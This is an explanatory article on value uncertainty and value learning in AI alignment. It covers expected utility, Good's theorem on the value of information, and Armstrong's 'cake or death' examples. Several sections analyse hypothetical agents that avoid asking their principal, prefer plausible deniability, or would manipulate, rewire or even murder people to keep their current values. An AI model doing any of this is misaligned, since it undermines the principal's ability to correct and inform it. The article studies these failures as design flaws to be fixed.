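# Value uncertainty: should an agent ask its principal which utility function is correct?

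## What does it mean for an agent to be unsure of its utility function?

An agent faces value uncertainty when it acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, without knowing exactly what that principal wants. A carer choosing meals for a patient who cannot speak faces this problem, as does a program booking travel for a new customer. Economists and statisticians have studied such agents for decades, and the problem is now standard in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers use the same few tools from decision theory as the economists and statisticians.

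### Utility, credence and policy

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal likes better. The numbers also represent how strong each preference is. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) describes a common way to find them. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the principal would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

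Credence measures how strongly someone believes something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a claim is true has a credence of 0.8 in it.

An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose an assistant packs the walker's bag, so that the walker is the principal and the assistant is the agent. A dry walk without the umbrella has utility 1, a soaking has utility 0, and a walk with the umbrella has utility 0.8 in any weather, because the umbrella is a nuisance to carry but keeps the walker dry. If the assistant's credence in rain is 0.3,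 leaving the umbrella behind has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Packing it has expected utility 0.8, so an assistant that maximises expected utility packs it.

Often an agent can learn something before it acts, and then it has to choose a whole plan rather than a single act. Such a plan is called a policy, and it specifies what the agent does after each thing it might observe, including each answer it might hear. "Look outside at eight, pack the umbrella if there are clouds, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and so is "pack it whatever the sky looks like". *Agents and Devices* (2018), a paper on how to judge whether a system behaves like an agent, formally defines a policy as a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action, so a plan that includes a coin toss is also a policy.

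### Not knowing what the principal wants

So far the assistant knows what the walker likes and is unsure only about the weather. Now suppose the assistant is new to the job. The walker may be as described, or may enjoy rain and hate carrying things, in which case any walk without the umbrella has utility 1 and any walk with it has utility 0. The assistant now has two candidate utility functions, either of which might describe what the walker wants.

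One natural approach is to average over the candidate utility functions as well as over the weather. With credence one half in each candidate, packing the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, and leaving it has 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, so the assistant leaves it. It would pack the umbrella only if its credence that the walker minds getting wet were above 10/11, or about 0.91. Even if the assistant knew from a perfect weather forecast whether the walker would get wet, it still wouldn't know whether the walker minds.

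Averaging of this kind predates the literature on AI alignment. In the 1970s Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of "adaptive utility" for a decision maker who is unsure of her own preferences and learns about them by trying things. Houlding, who developed the theory further, argues that if she accepts the traditional axioms of utility, she should maximise her expected adaptive utility, which is the average just described. Boutilier (2003) discussed the version with a principal, in which software makes decisions for a user and holds a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have. Such software maximises what Boutilier called "expected expected utility", because it averages once over what may happen and once over what the user may want.

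### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey based a design for very capable AI systems on this idea in *Learning What to Value* (2011). A reinforcement learning agent learns to collect as much of a reward signal as it can, so reward is its goal. Dewey argued that since reward is not what people want, a highly intelligent agent of this type will often work at cross-purposes to them. He proposed replacing it with a value learner. According to *Value Learning*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, a value learner starts with a pool of possible utility functions rather than a single one. It assigns each a probability, given its history of observations and actions, and acts on the weighted sum. Its designers do not need to know the right utility function beforehand, but they do need to supply a rule for what counts as evidence about it.

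Dewey's original equation deals with streams of observations and actions. A note credited to Dewey, from the wiki of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses possible worlds instead, and later work has mostly kept that form. The agent picks the action *a*, out of the set A of actions open to it, that makes this sum largest:

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

Here *e* is the evidence the agent already has, and *w* is a possible world, meaning a complete course of events, past and future. P(w | e, a) is the agent's credence that *w* is the actual world, given that evidence and that it takes action *a*. Estimating this is ordinary prediction, except that the world includes the agent's own later actions, so the agent has to work out what it will do later to judge what to do now, as a chess player does.

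The part in square brackets concerns values. Here *u* ranges over the candidate utility functions, and u(w) is the utility that a candidate assigns to the world *w*. C(u) is the claim that *u* is the correct utility function, and P(C(u) | w) is the credence given to that claim if *w* is the actual world. Dewey's note gives the example of an AI that trusts its programmers completely. A candidate that ranks cake above death gets probability 1 in a world where the programmers have said that cake is better than death, and probability 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. A less trusting agent could give a candidate only 99% even in a world where every programmer it asks endorses that candidate.

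We can apply the formula to leaving the umbrella at home. If it rains, the bracketed term is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because one sort of walker is miserable and the other is delighted. If it stays dry, the term is 1. Weighting these values by the credences of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather gives 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85, as before.

A commenter on Dewey's note raised a mathematically correct objection. Once the designers have fixed P(C(u) | w), the whole bracket depends only on *w*, so it is itself a utility function, though a complicated one. The agent that seemed unsure of its values is therefore an ordinary maximiser of a single function. Writing the bracket out is still useful because it shows that the designers have to choose which candidates to include and which events count as evidence for each. A poor choice can give the agent reasons to avoid learning what its principal wants.

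### Facts, values and the word "correct"

Some designs keep uncertainty about the world separate from uncertainty about utility. The agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has one set of beliefs about how the world behaves and another about which utility function is right. If it plays chess, it uses the first set to predict the position that follows a move and the second to judge which positions are worth reaching. It could make those predictions perfectly without knowing whether it is supposed to win.

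Beliefs about facts affect what the agent expects to happen, while beliefs about which candidate utility function is correct affect how much it values each outcome. Mistakes about the utility function can also be harder for the agent to discover. An assistant that wrongly predicts dry weather will see the rain, but one that is wrong about what the walker wants may see nothing unusual unless the walker complains and its designers have made complaints count as evidence. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) points to another difference, which is that an agent learning values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn others.

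In his note, Dewey lists what makes a utility function correct among the formula's open problems, and wonders whether C(u) should mean that *u* is true or that humans believe it. Armstrong avoids taking a position on moral truth. He uses "moral fact" to mean any fact that the programmers have made relevant to the agent's values, and P(C(u) | w) describes how the agent works, not how it ought to behave. For an agent with a principal, the simplest reading is that a candidate is correct if it describes what the principal wants. Correctness is then a matter of fact about a person, and an agent with the correct utility function can still do something dreadful if its principal wants something dreadful.

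*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) similarly distinguishes what operators intend from what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Operators who tell a machine to cure cancer intend it to do so without stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects, and a system that learned this much would be acting as they intend. Soares treats the question of what they would want on reflection separately, as one of normative uncertainty. Learning what the operators intend may be enough for a concrete goal like a cure, but it may not be enough when they do not know what they intend.

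### Cake or death

The best-known small example of value uncertainty comes from *Cake, or death!*, a 2012 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The title comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch about how bad the Church of England would be at extremism. The sketch is part of the stand-up show *Dress to Kill*, according to the British Comedy Guide's *Eddie Izzard* page.

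In Armstrong's version, an agent can either make one cake or cause three deaths, but not both. It has two candidate utility functions and gives each a credence of one half. One is the number of cakes made and the other is the number of deaths caused, so the second function treats deaths as good. Before acting, the agent may ask its programmer, the principal, which function is right. Asking has no downside, and the answer removes the agent's uncertainty.

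| What the agent does | Utility if the cake candidate is correct | Utility if the death candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one cake | 1 | 0 |
| Causes three deaths | 0 | 3 |

When the agent asks, its credence in the cake candidate goes to 1 if it hears "cake" and to 0 if it hears "death". If it never asks, the credence stays at one half. The agent doesn't have the reader's background knowledge of what a decent programmer would say. It has only the two candidates, the even split between them and the numbers in the table. Those numbers are deliberately uneven, so that the agent can produce more of what the death candidate counts than of what the cake candidate counts.

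The agent has three options. It can act on its best guess and immediately make the cake or cause the deaths. It can hedge, but since it can't make half a cake and cause one and a half deaths, it would have to choose at random, with a coin toss or at some other odds. Or it can ask, then make the cake if the answer is "cake" and cause the deaths if the answer is "death". The agent could also ask and then ignore the answer, but Armstrong assumes that once it has the answer, it cares only about what the programmer endorsed, so it does as the answer directs.

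The table also assumes that a cake, if the principal wants cakes, counts for as much as a death, if the principal wants deaths. Armstrong stipulates this by giving each one unit of utility. Utility theory provides no way to convert one candidate's units into another's, and Boutilier warned that decisions based on the weighted sum are sensitive to how one writes the candidates down.

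## When is a question about values worth asking?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting. Good had ordinary facts in mind, but his proof also works for values if the agent treats the correct utility function as another unknown fact. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) point out that Cyert and DeGroot treated values this way, as an unknown parameter. They also prove a separate theorem about agents that refine their values.

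### Good's theorem

Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes Ayer's example of a bet on a horse named Eclipse. One probability that Eclipse will win is based only on the fact that a champion jockey will ride it, and another is based on everything the bettor knows. Each may be correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that using more evidence never lowers the bettor's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had proved a version of this in the 1920s, in a manuscript later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

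The proof is short. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence that candidate utility function uᵢ is correct, let uᵢ(a) be the utility of act *a* according to that candidate, and let P(k | i) be the credence that the agent will hear answer *k* if uᵢ is correct. Now define

g(k, a) = Σᵢ pᵢ × P(k | i) × uᵢ(a)

The term g(k, a) is the part of the expected utility of *a* that comes from cases where the answer is *k*. The agent will hear exactly one answer, so adding g(k, a) over all answers gives the whole expected utility of *a*.

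An agent that acts without asking has to choose one act for all these cases, and the best it can expect is

max_a Σₖ g(k, a)

An agent that asks can choose a different act after each answer. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, implies that once it has heard *k* the best act is the one with the largest g(k, a). Before asking, it can therefore expect

Σₖ max_a g(k, a)

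Let *a\** be the agent's best act if it doesn't ask. For each answer *k*, the largest g(k, a) is at least as large as g(k, a\*), because *a\** is still available. Adding over the answers shows that free information never lowers the expected utility of the agent's best choice. It raises that utility if and only if some answer that the agent thinks possible would make another act better than *a\**.

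In the umbrella example, the value of asking depends on how likely the assistant thinks rain is. When its credence in rain is 0.3, an assistant that can't ask leaves the umbrella at home, for an expected utility of 0.85. If it could ask, it would pack the umbrella for a walker who minds the rain (0.8) and leave it for one who enjoys the rain (1), for an average of 0.9, so the question is worth 0.05. If its credence in rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.9 even to a walker who minds the rain, against 0.8 for packing it. The assistant will then leave it whatever the walker says, so asking is worth nothing, even though the assistant is as unsure as before about what the walker wants.

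Good extended the argument to evidence that an agent already has. He pointed out that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the theorem supports doing it when it takes negligible time and effort. An assistant with a file of the walker's old messages should read it before deciding.

The answer also doesn't have to be a clear statement. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* (1990) reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers experiences that shift a person's credences without the person learning any particular sentence. A principal's hesitant tone might be such an experience.

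### What the answer is worth in cake or death

If the agent in *Cake, or death!* doesn't ask, making the cake has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and causing three deaths has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so its best choice is to cause the deaths. If it asks and gets a perfect answer, it is equally likely to make a cake worth 1 or cause deaths worth 3, for an expected utility of 2. Asking is therefore worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

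All of that gain comes from the answer "cake". If the principal says "death", the agent does what it would have done without asking. If the principal says "cake", the agent makes a cake, worth 1, instead of choosing three deaths, which would be worth 0. The agent has a credence of one half that the answer will be "cake", so the expected gain is 0.5.

The agent should therefore give up as much as 0.5 utility to get the answer, and should act on its guess if asking would lose more than that. This assumes the loss is the same whichever candidate utility function is correct. Asking can instead reduce how much the agent does afterwards, for example by delaying it. If asking wastes a fraction *f* of the later cake or deaths, the agent's expected utility is 2 × (1 − *f*), which is still more than 1.5 as long as *f* is below one quarter.

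The agent might begin with some other credence. Let *p* be its credence in the cake candidate. Making the cake has an expected utility of p, causing the deaths has 3(1 − p), and acting on a perfect answer has p + 3(1 − p). Subtracting the better of the first two from the third leaves the worse of them, so the question is worth

the smaller of p and 3(1 − p)

| Credence in cake | Best act without asking | Expected utility without asking | Expected utility with a perfect answer | Value of the question |
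|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Three deaths | 2.70 | 2.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | Three deaths | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | Either | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | One cake | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | One cake | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.03 |

The value of asking is highest at p = 3/4, where the two acts look equally good and the agent stands to lose most by guessing. Asking is worth less at p = 1/2, even though the agent is least sure of the values there, because causing the deaths looks three times as good as making the cake.

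The value of a perfect answer is the probability the agent gives to its best guess being wrong, multiplied by the loss from that mistake. Causing deaths for a principal who wanted cake loses one unit of utility, and making a cake for a principal who wanted deaths loses three. So an agent that is 95% sure its principal wants cake should give up as much as 0.15 units for an answer, while one that is 95% sure its principal wants deaths should give up only 0.05 at most.

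These values depend on Armstrong's choice of units. If the agent instead rescaled both candidate utility functions so that the best available outcome was worth 1 under each, the question would be worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, which peaks at p = 1/2. On either scale, if asking loses no utility, a perfect answer has positive value at every credence strictly between 0 and 1. The agent needs a way to compare the candidates' units only when it has to decide how much utility to give up for an answer. Some methods for deciding when a language model should ask its user a question also estimate the value of asking, and they need the same comparison.

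### Unreliable answers

The principal may misspeak or the agent may mishear. Go back to even credences, and suppose the answer is right with probability *q*, whichever candidate is correct. An agent that does as the answer directs has an expected utility of

0.5 × q × 1 + 0.5 × q × 3 = 2q

If the answer is right with probability *q*, asking yields an expected utility of 2*q*. Not asking yields 1.5, so asking is better only if *q* is above 3/4. If *q* is 0.9, asking yields 1.8 and the question is worth 0.3. If asking also lowers utility by a fixed amount *c*, *q* has to be above 3/4 + *c*/2.

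Below 3/4 the question is worth nothing at all. Take an answer that is right 70% of the time. After hearing "cake", the agent has a credence of 0.7 in the cake candidate, so a cake has an expected utility of 0.7. Three deaths have an expected utility of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The agent would cause the deaths even though the principal had just told it to make a cake, and it would certainly cause them after hearing "death". Since neither answer changes what it does, it has no reason to ask. (If the answer were right less than a quarter of the time, it would be useful again, because the agent could do the opposite.)

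Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1984 how the first small amount of information can be worth nothing, unlike the many goods with diminishing returns, whose first unit is worth most. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, illustrates this with problems that have finitely many acts worth considering, where a small change in belief may leave the best act unchanged. He also shows that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that returns diminish throughout on one natural measure.

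Two answers can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose the agent can ask two people who know the principal. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both say "cake", the agent's credence in the cake candidate rises to about 0.84, which is above 3/4, so it makes the cake. The two answers together are worth 0.11, but an agent that considered each question separately would ask neither.

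How reliable an answer has to be to be useful also depends on how close the agent is to changing its mind. At p = 3/4 the two acts are tied, so any answer that is right more than half the time can break the tie. An answer that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.15 at p = 3/4 but nothing at p = 1/2.

### When free information can hurt

London and Mohseni list the conditions under which the theorem holds: information is free, the agent's acts do not alter which state of the world is actual, its credences form a proper and countably additive prior, and it stays consistent over time. Each condition has known counterexamples, and several of them could come up when an agent asks what its principal wants.

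#### Free information

Even free information can make an act less valuable. In an example from the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and make the reader prefer the biography, so the reader is better off choosing without the summary. Asking a friend what she would like for her birthday can similarly make the gift less valuable, if part of what she wants is a surprise.

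Other people may also react to the information. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) considered traders who hold claims to corn that pay out differently in good years and bad ones. If only one trader learns which sort of year is coming, that trader can profit by selling the claims that will turn out worthless. But if a community of identical traders all learn it together, prices adjust at once and everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community should pay nothing for the news.

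News can harm traders who hold different claims if it arrives before they trade. For example, one farmer might have 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and none in a dry year, while another has the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely and both farmers dislike risk, they will agree beforehand to share, and each will have 50 sacks for certain. If someone announces the weather before they agree, the farmer who will have the corn has no reason to share it. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse traders would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. An agent buying a house for its principal has a simpler version of this problem, because asking in front of the seller how badly the principal wants the house may raise the price.

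#### Acts that do not alter the states

Good's proof assumes that finding something out does not change it. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, so it has already been used up by the time they need it.

A subtler failure arises when an act is evidence about the state without causing it. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A good predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them, and recommends taking only the opaque box. Suppose the chooser can look inside it first. Whatever they see, they will then take both boxes, since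 that yields $1,000 more. Choosing to look is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, and as Skyrms points out, an evidential decision theorist will decline to look, even though looking is free.

Skyrms argued that the theorem does hold for causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this with another pair of boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that the chooser would look out of the window to check for rain, or $2 in a white box if she predicted that the chooser would not. The chooser thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, the chooser takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. After looking, the chooser becomes confident that the money is in the black box and takes that one, but by the chooser's original credences it is worth only $0.50. A causal theorist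 therefore prefers not to look, even though the rain has no bearing on the boxes. The chooser switches boxes because they learn that they looked, whatever the weather. The objection requires a predictor who sets the payoffs according to whether she expects the chooser to look. Cake or death has no such predictor, so the objection does not affect the value of 0.5.

#### Proper, countably additive credences

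A prior is the set of credences an agent starts with. It is proper if the credences add up to 1, and countably additive if the credence that some possibility in an infinite list of mutually exclusive ones is true equals the sum of the credences in each. A prior that makes all whole numbers equally likely cannot be both, because the credences would add up to infinity if each were positive and to 0 if each were 0.

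Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that free information can hurt agents with priors like these. In a variant of cake or death, suppose the principal has written a whole number on a slip of paper. If the principal wants cakes, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the principal wants deaths, the agent thinks every number equally likely, so each has a credence of 0. Any number the agent might read has a positive probability only under the cake candidate, so the agent knows in advance that reading it will make it certain that the principal wants cakes. By its present credences, making a cake has an expected utility of 0.5 and causing deaths has 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1 unit of expected utility to avoid reading the slip. An agent with finitely many candidates and finitely many possible answers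 never has this problem.

Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that on plausible decision rules Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. Suppose the principal answers by lighting a red lamp or a green one, and the agent has no idea which colour means cake. Its credence in the cake candidate is exactly one half beforehand, but after it sees a red lamp, that credence could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent judges each act by the lowest expected utility in the range, the value of causing the deaths drops from 1.5 to 0. Even by choosing at random between the acts, the agent cannot guarantee an expected utility above 0.75, so it would rather not see the lamp. An agent that could commit to a whole policy beforehand might look at the lamp, cause the deaths anyway and keep its 1.5. Bradley and Steele therefore expect much of the controversy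 to be about how such an agent should handle a sequence of decisions.

#### An agent that will act on what it learns

Good's proof assumes that the agent knows it will revise its credences correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms describes a prisoner who believes his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Skyrms also describes a "compulsive loser", who learns correctly but then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. In cake or death, either fault would lead the agent to cause deaths after hearing "cake" and make a cake after hearing "death". Asking would then have an expected utility of 0, so the agent would do better to act on its guess, which has an expected utility of 1.5.

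Skyrms reduces what the theorem needs from the agent's learning to one condition, that the agent trust its later credences. If it supposes that its later credence in a claim will be *x*, its present credence under that supposition should also be *x*. Its present credence must therefore equal the average of the later credences it expects. In cake or death, a perfect answer is equally likely to move the credence in cake to 1 or to 0, and the average is the one half that the agent began with. Ulysses does not meet this condition before he hears the Sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe but does not believe it will make them safer, so he takes steps to avoid hearing it and to stop himself from acting on it if he does.

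An agent that learns about values can also fail because of how it scores outcomes. The expected utility of 2 for asking assumes that the agent uses the cake candidate to judge the cake it makes after the answer "cake", and the death candidate to judge the deaths it causes after the answer "death". An agent that scored those outcomes in some other way could reject a free and perfect answer.

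## Why would an agent that learns its values avoid asking?

An agent must start with some values, because otherwise it would have no reason to do anything, including learn. Those initial values can give it a reason to steer what it learns about its values towards the result they favour, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection. The simplest way to do this is not to ask at all. A capable agent could also ask when people are tired, ask leading questions, or choose its examples. People tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar, so an agent that is supposed to generalise from simple examples could pick whichever suited it.

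Between 2012 and 2015, Armstrong used the "cake or death" problem to describe three faults that would lead an agent to avoid asking. In all three, the agent calculates correctly, but its designers gave it a faulty formula or learning rule.

### Judging later acts by present values

The first fault, which *Cake, or death!* calls the naive problem, comes from a small change to Dewey's formula. Where the correct formula has P(C(u) | w), the naive agent uses P(C(u) | e, a), the credence that *u* is correct given the evidence *e* it has now and the action *a* it is about to take. It picks the action that makes this sum largest:

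Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | e, a) ]

The agent doesn't know what its principal will say, so P(C(u) | e, a) is one half for both candidates whether it asks or not. It therefore counts every cake as 0.5 and every death as 0.5, even in the world where the principal has just said "cake". It also predicts, correctly, that it will do as the answer directs. So its two options score

asking: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

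not asking: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent doesn't ask, and causes three deaths. It would even give up as much as 0.5 units of utility to stop the principal from telling it the answer.

No other starting credence would make the naive agent prefer asking. Asking leads to either the cake or the deaths, so its score is an average of the agent's present scores for those two acts and can't exceed the higher one. At a credence of 3/4 in the cake candidate, the two acts tie and a perfect answer is actually worth more than at any other credence, but the naive agent is indifferent to asking.

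The naive agent expects its later self to act on values it doesn't yet share, so it treats learning as a loss of control. Armstrong describes the fix as judging the agent's future acts by its future values. The agent can do this without abandoning its present values. Its present credence in the cake candidate is one half, but its credence conditional on the principal saying "cake" is already 1, and it should use that conditional credence to score the cake it would make in that case. The correct formula does this and gives asking its proper score of 2. The mistake is obvious in an example this small, but Armstrong warns that designers can easily make it without noticing, and points out that Dewey's 2011 paper mixes the two formulas.

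### Learning only from answers it hears

The correct formula isn't enough if the designers have chosen a poor rule for what counts as evidence. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that its principal will say "cake" if asked. Its designers, however, gave it a rule under which its credences about values change only when the principal actually speaks. This is the sophisticated problem. If the agent asks, it will hear "cake" and make a cake. If it stays silent, it keeps its even credences. The scores are

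asking: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

not asking: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths, even though it knows what the answer would have been. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability, as when a manager avoids finding out how the sales team meets its targets.

The same rule can also make an agent much too keen to ask. Suppose it can make three cakes or cause one death, and it again knows that the principal will say "cake". It makes three cakes whether or not it asks, but it scores them at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 if it stays silent and at 3 if it asks. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 units to hear an answer that it already knows and that won't change what it does. By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, such an answer has no value, so the entire 1.5 comes from the faulty rule.

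This can happen even if the agent isn't certain of the answer. With the original numbers, if it thinks the principal will say "cake" with probability *r*, the expected score for asking is r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3, or 3 − 2r. That is below 1.5 when *r* is above 3/4, so an agent that is 80% sure of hearing "cake" would rather not ask, even though its credence in the cake candidate is still one half.

### Statements that mix facts and values

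Armstrong's third fault involves statements that combine values and facts. He called it the "ultra-sophisticated" problem in 2014 and treated it as a form of the sophisticated problem in 2015. "Mixed problem" is a clearer name, and it reserves "sophisticated" for the agent that foresees an answer of just "cake" or "death".

In the 2015 version, the agent can make either three of one thing (the easy option) or one of the other (the hard option). Cake is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the agent will find out which before it has to act. The agent gives each of the two candidate utility functions a credence of 0.5. Without further information about which function is correct, it will make three of the easy option, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

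Now a reliable source tells the agent that "the moral value is the hard one". Once the agent finds out which option is hard, it will know that option is correct and make one of it, for a utility of 1. Its expected utility has dropped from 1.5 to 1, but its credence in the cake candidate is still one half. The statement rules out the case where cake is correct and easy and the case where death is correct and easy. The two remaining cases are equally likely, and cake is correct in one of them.

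The 2014 version has different numbers. The agent gets one attempt at making one cake or causing one death. The easy task always succeeds and the hard one succeeds a tenth of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it chooses at random, it succeeds with probability 0.55 and has produced the right thing in half of those successes, so its expected utility is 0.275. Then it overhears that the hard task is the moral one. From then on its expected utility is at most 0.1, even if it learns everything else. Armstrong concluded that the agent would much rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker, or not had the conversation.

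Commenters at the time asked how this differed from bad news, which an ordinary agent has no reason to avoid. Refusing to look at the result of a race doesn't improve a gambler's chances of having won. In the mixed problem, though, the agent's score depends on whether it hears the statement. Under its learning rule, if it never hears that the hard option is the moral one, it still gives cake a credence of one half after learning that cake is hard, so it can make three deaths and count them as 1.5. To have a reason to avoid listening, the agent must also foresee what it will hear. If it thought the source equally likely to name the hard option or the easy one, it would expect a score of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 from listening, which is more than 1.5, so it would listen.

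### Conservation of expected ethics

The sophisticated and mixed problems both need an agent that knows how its values would change but keeps its old values for as long as it doesn't ask. With ordinary facts this would plainly be a mistake. Someone who knows that the evening forecast will convince them it is going to rain should already expect rain. *Bayesian* agents, which revise their credences by Bayes's theorem, never make this mistake. Let *h* be any claim, and *k* any of the answers the agent might hear. The average of its later credences in *h*, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is, comes to

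Σₖ P(k) × P(h | k) = Σₖ P(h and k) = P(h)

So the agent can expect its credence to change, but not in a particular direction. This result takes its name from *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a LessWrong post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Skyrms found that Good's theorem depends on a closely related condition, that the agent trusts its later credences.

Armstrong's remedy is to require the same of credences about values. For every candidate utility function *u* and every action *a*, he wants

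E( P(C(u) | a) ) = P(C(u))

The left side is the credence in *u* that the agent expects to end up with if it takes action *a*, and the right side is its credence now. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn a great deal, since an answer it can't predict may move its credence all the way to 0 or 1.

An agent that obeys the condition has no reason to avoid asking in the sophisticated problem. If it knows that asking would raise its credence in the cake candidate to 1, its credence must already be 1. Causing three deaths without asking is then worth 0. Its best option without asking is to make the cake, which is worth 1, the same as asking. If it expects to hear "cake" with probability *r*, its current credence in cake must also be *r*. The gain from asking is then the value of perfect information at that credence, which is never negative.

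The naive agent expects its credence in cake to average one half whatever it does, so it satisfies the condition but still refuses to ask. Fixing this requires the correct formula as well as the condition.

Nor does this first version of the condition deal with the mixed problem, because cake and death are in symmetrical positions there. Whether or not the agent listens, it expects to end up with a credence of one half in each. What changes is its credence given a further fact. Suppose that cake is hard. If the agent has heard that the hard option is the moral one, its credence in cake is 1, and if it has avoided hearing this, its credence is one half. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition to cover every fact *h*:

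E( P(C(u) | h, a) ) = P(C(u) | h)

Now the agent that knows what it would hear must already be certain that cake is correct if cake is hard, and that death is correct if death is hard. It will make one unit of the hard option, for a utility of 1, whether or not it listens, so it gains nothing by avoiding the answer.

Armstrong thought this stronger condition was new, said he didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied it, and suspected that "every fact" might be too strong a requirement. A small example supports this suspicion. Let *h* be the fact that the agent makes a cake. If the agent's policy is to ask and follow the answer, then given *h*, cake is certainly correct. If its policy is to make a cake without asking, the credence that cake is correct given *h* is one half. The condition fails even though nothing is wrong with the agent, so *h* has to range only over facts that the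 agent's actions don't affect.

The weaker version doesn't rule out manipulating the principal's answer. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) describes an agent that builds a robot to rewire people at random to give one answer or the other. A second robot predicts people's answers and rewires them to say the opposite. Both robots leave the expected credence at one half. In cake or death, an agent would expect a utility of 2 whether it had its principal rewired at random or asked her honestly. The stronger condition rules out both robots, provided that what the principal would have said if left alone counts as one of the facts. Given that she would have said "cake", an honest question takes the agent's credence in cake to 1, random rewiring takes it to one half on average, and the second robot takes it to 0.

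(Ryan Carey, commenting on the 2016 post, pointed out that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had discussed roughly the same condition in 2008, under the name "Weak Desire Reflection".)

### Would an ordinary Bayesian agent need the condition?

Several of Armstrong's readers objected that a properly built agent would obey the condition automatically. Suppose it has a single prior covering both what the principal wants and what she would say if asked. For a principal who reports her wishes correctly 90% of the time, the prior might look like this:

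| | She would say "cake" | She would say "death" |
|---|---|---|
| She wants cakes | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| She wants deaths | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If this agent works out that she would say "cake", only the left-hand column remains possible, and its credence that she wants cakes becomes 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, whether or not it asks. A cake is then worth 0.9 and three deaths 0.3, so it makes the cake. It has no reason to avoid the question or to ask it, since it already knows the answer. The same kind of prior deals with the mixed problem, because an agent that foresees being told that the hard option is the moral one has already taken that answer into account.

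A commenter on *Cake, or death!* traced the problem to Armstrong's definition of a world. A world in his sense includes only what actually happens, so an agent that stays silent is in a third world where the principal has said nothing. If a world also included what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies, the principal's answer would be part of it whether or not the agent asked, and the problem seems to go away.

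Another commenter, replying to Armstrong's post *Learning values versus indifference*, argued that agents manipulate people only if they treat what people say as the truth about values rather than as evidence for it. An AI that learns morality from button presses will press the buttons itself if it takes the presses to be morality, but not if it thinks morality is one of several causes of the presses, because it knows that its own presses have a different cause. On this view, Dewey's original agent has no motive to manipulate anyone, and the difficulty is that nobody knows how to write down the world model it needs.

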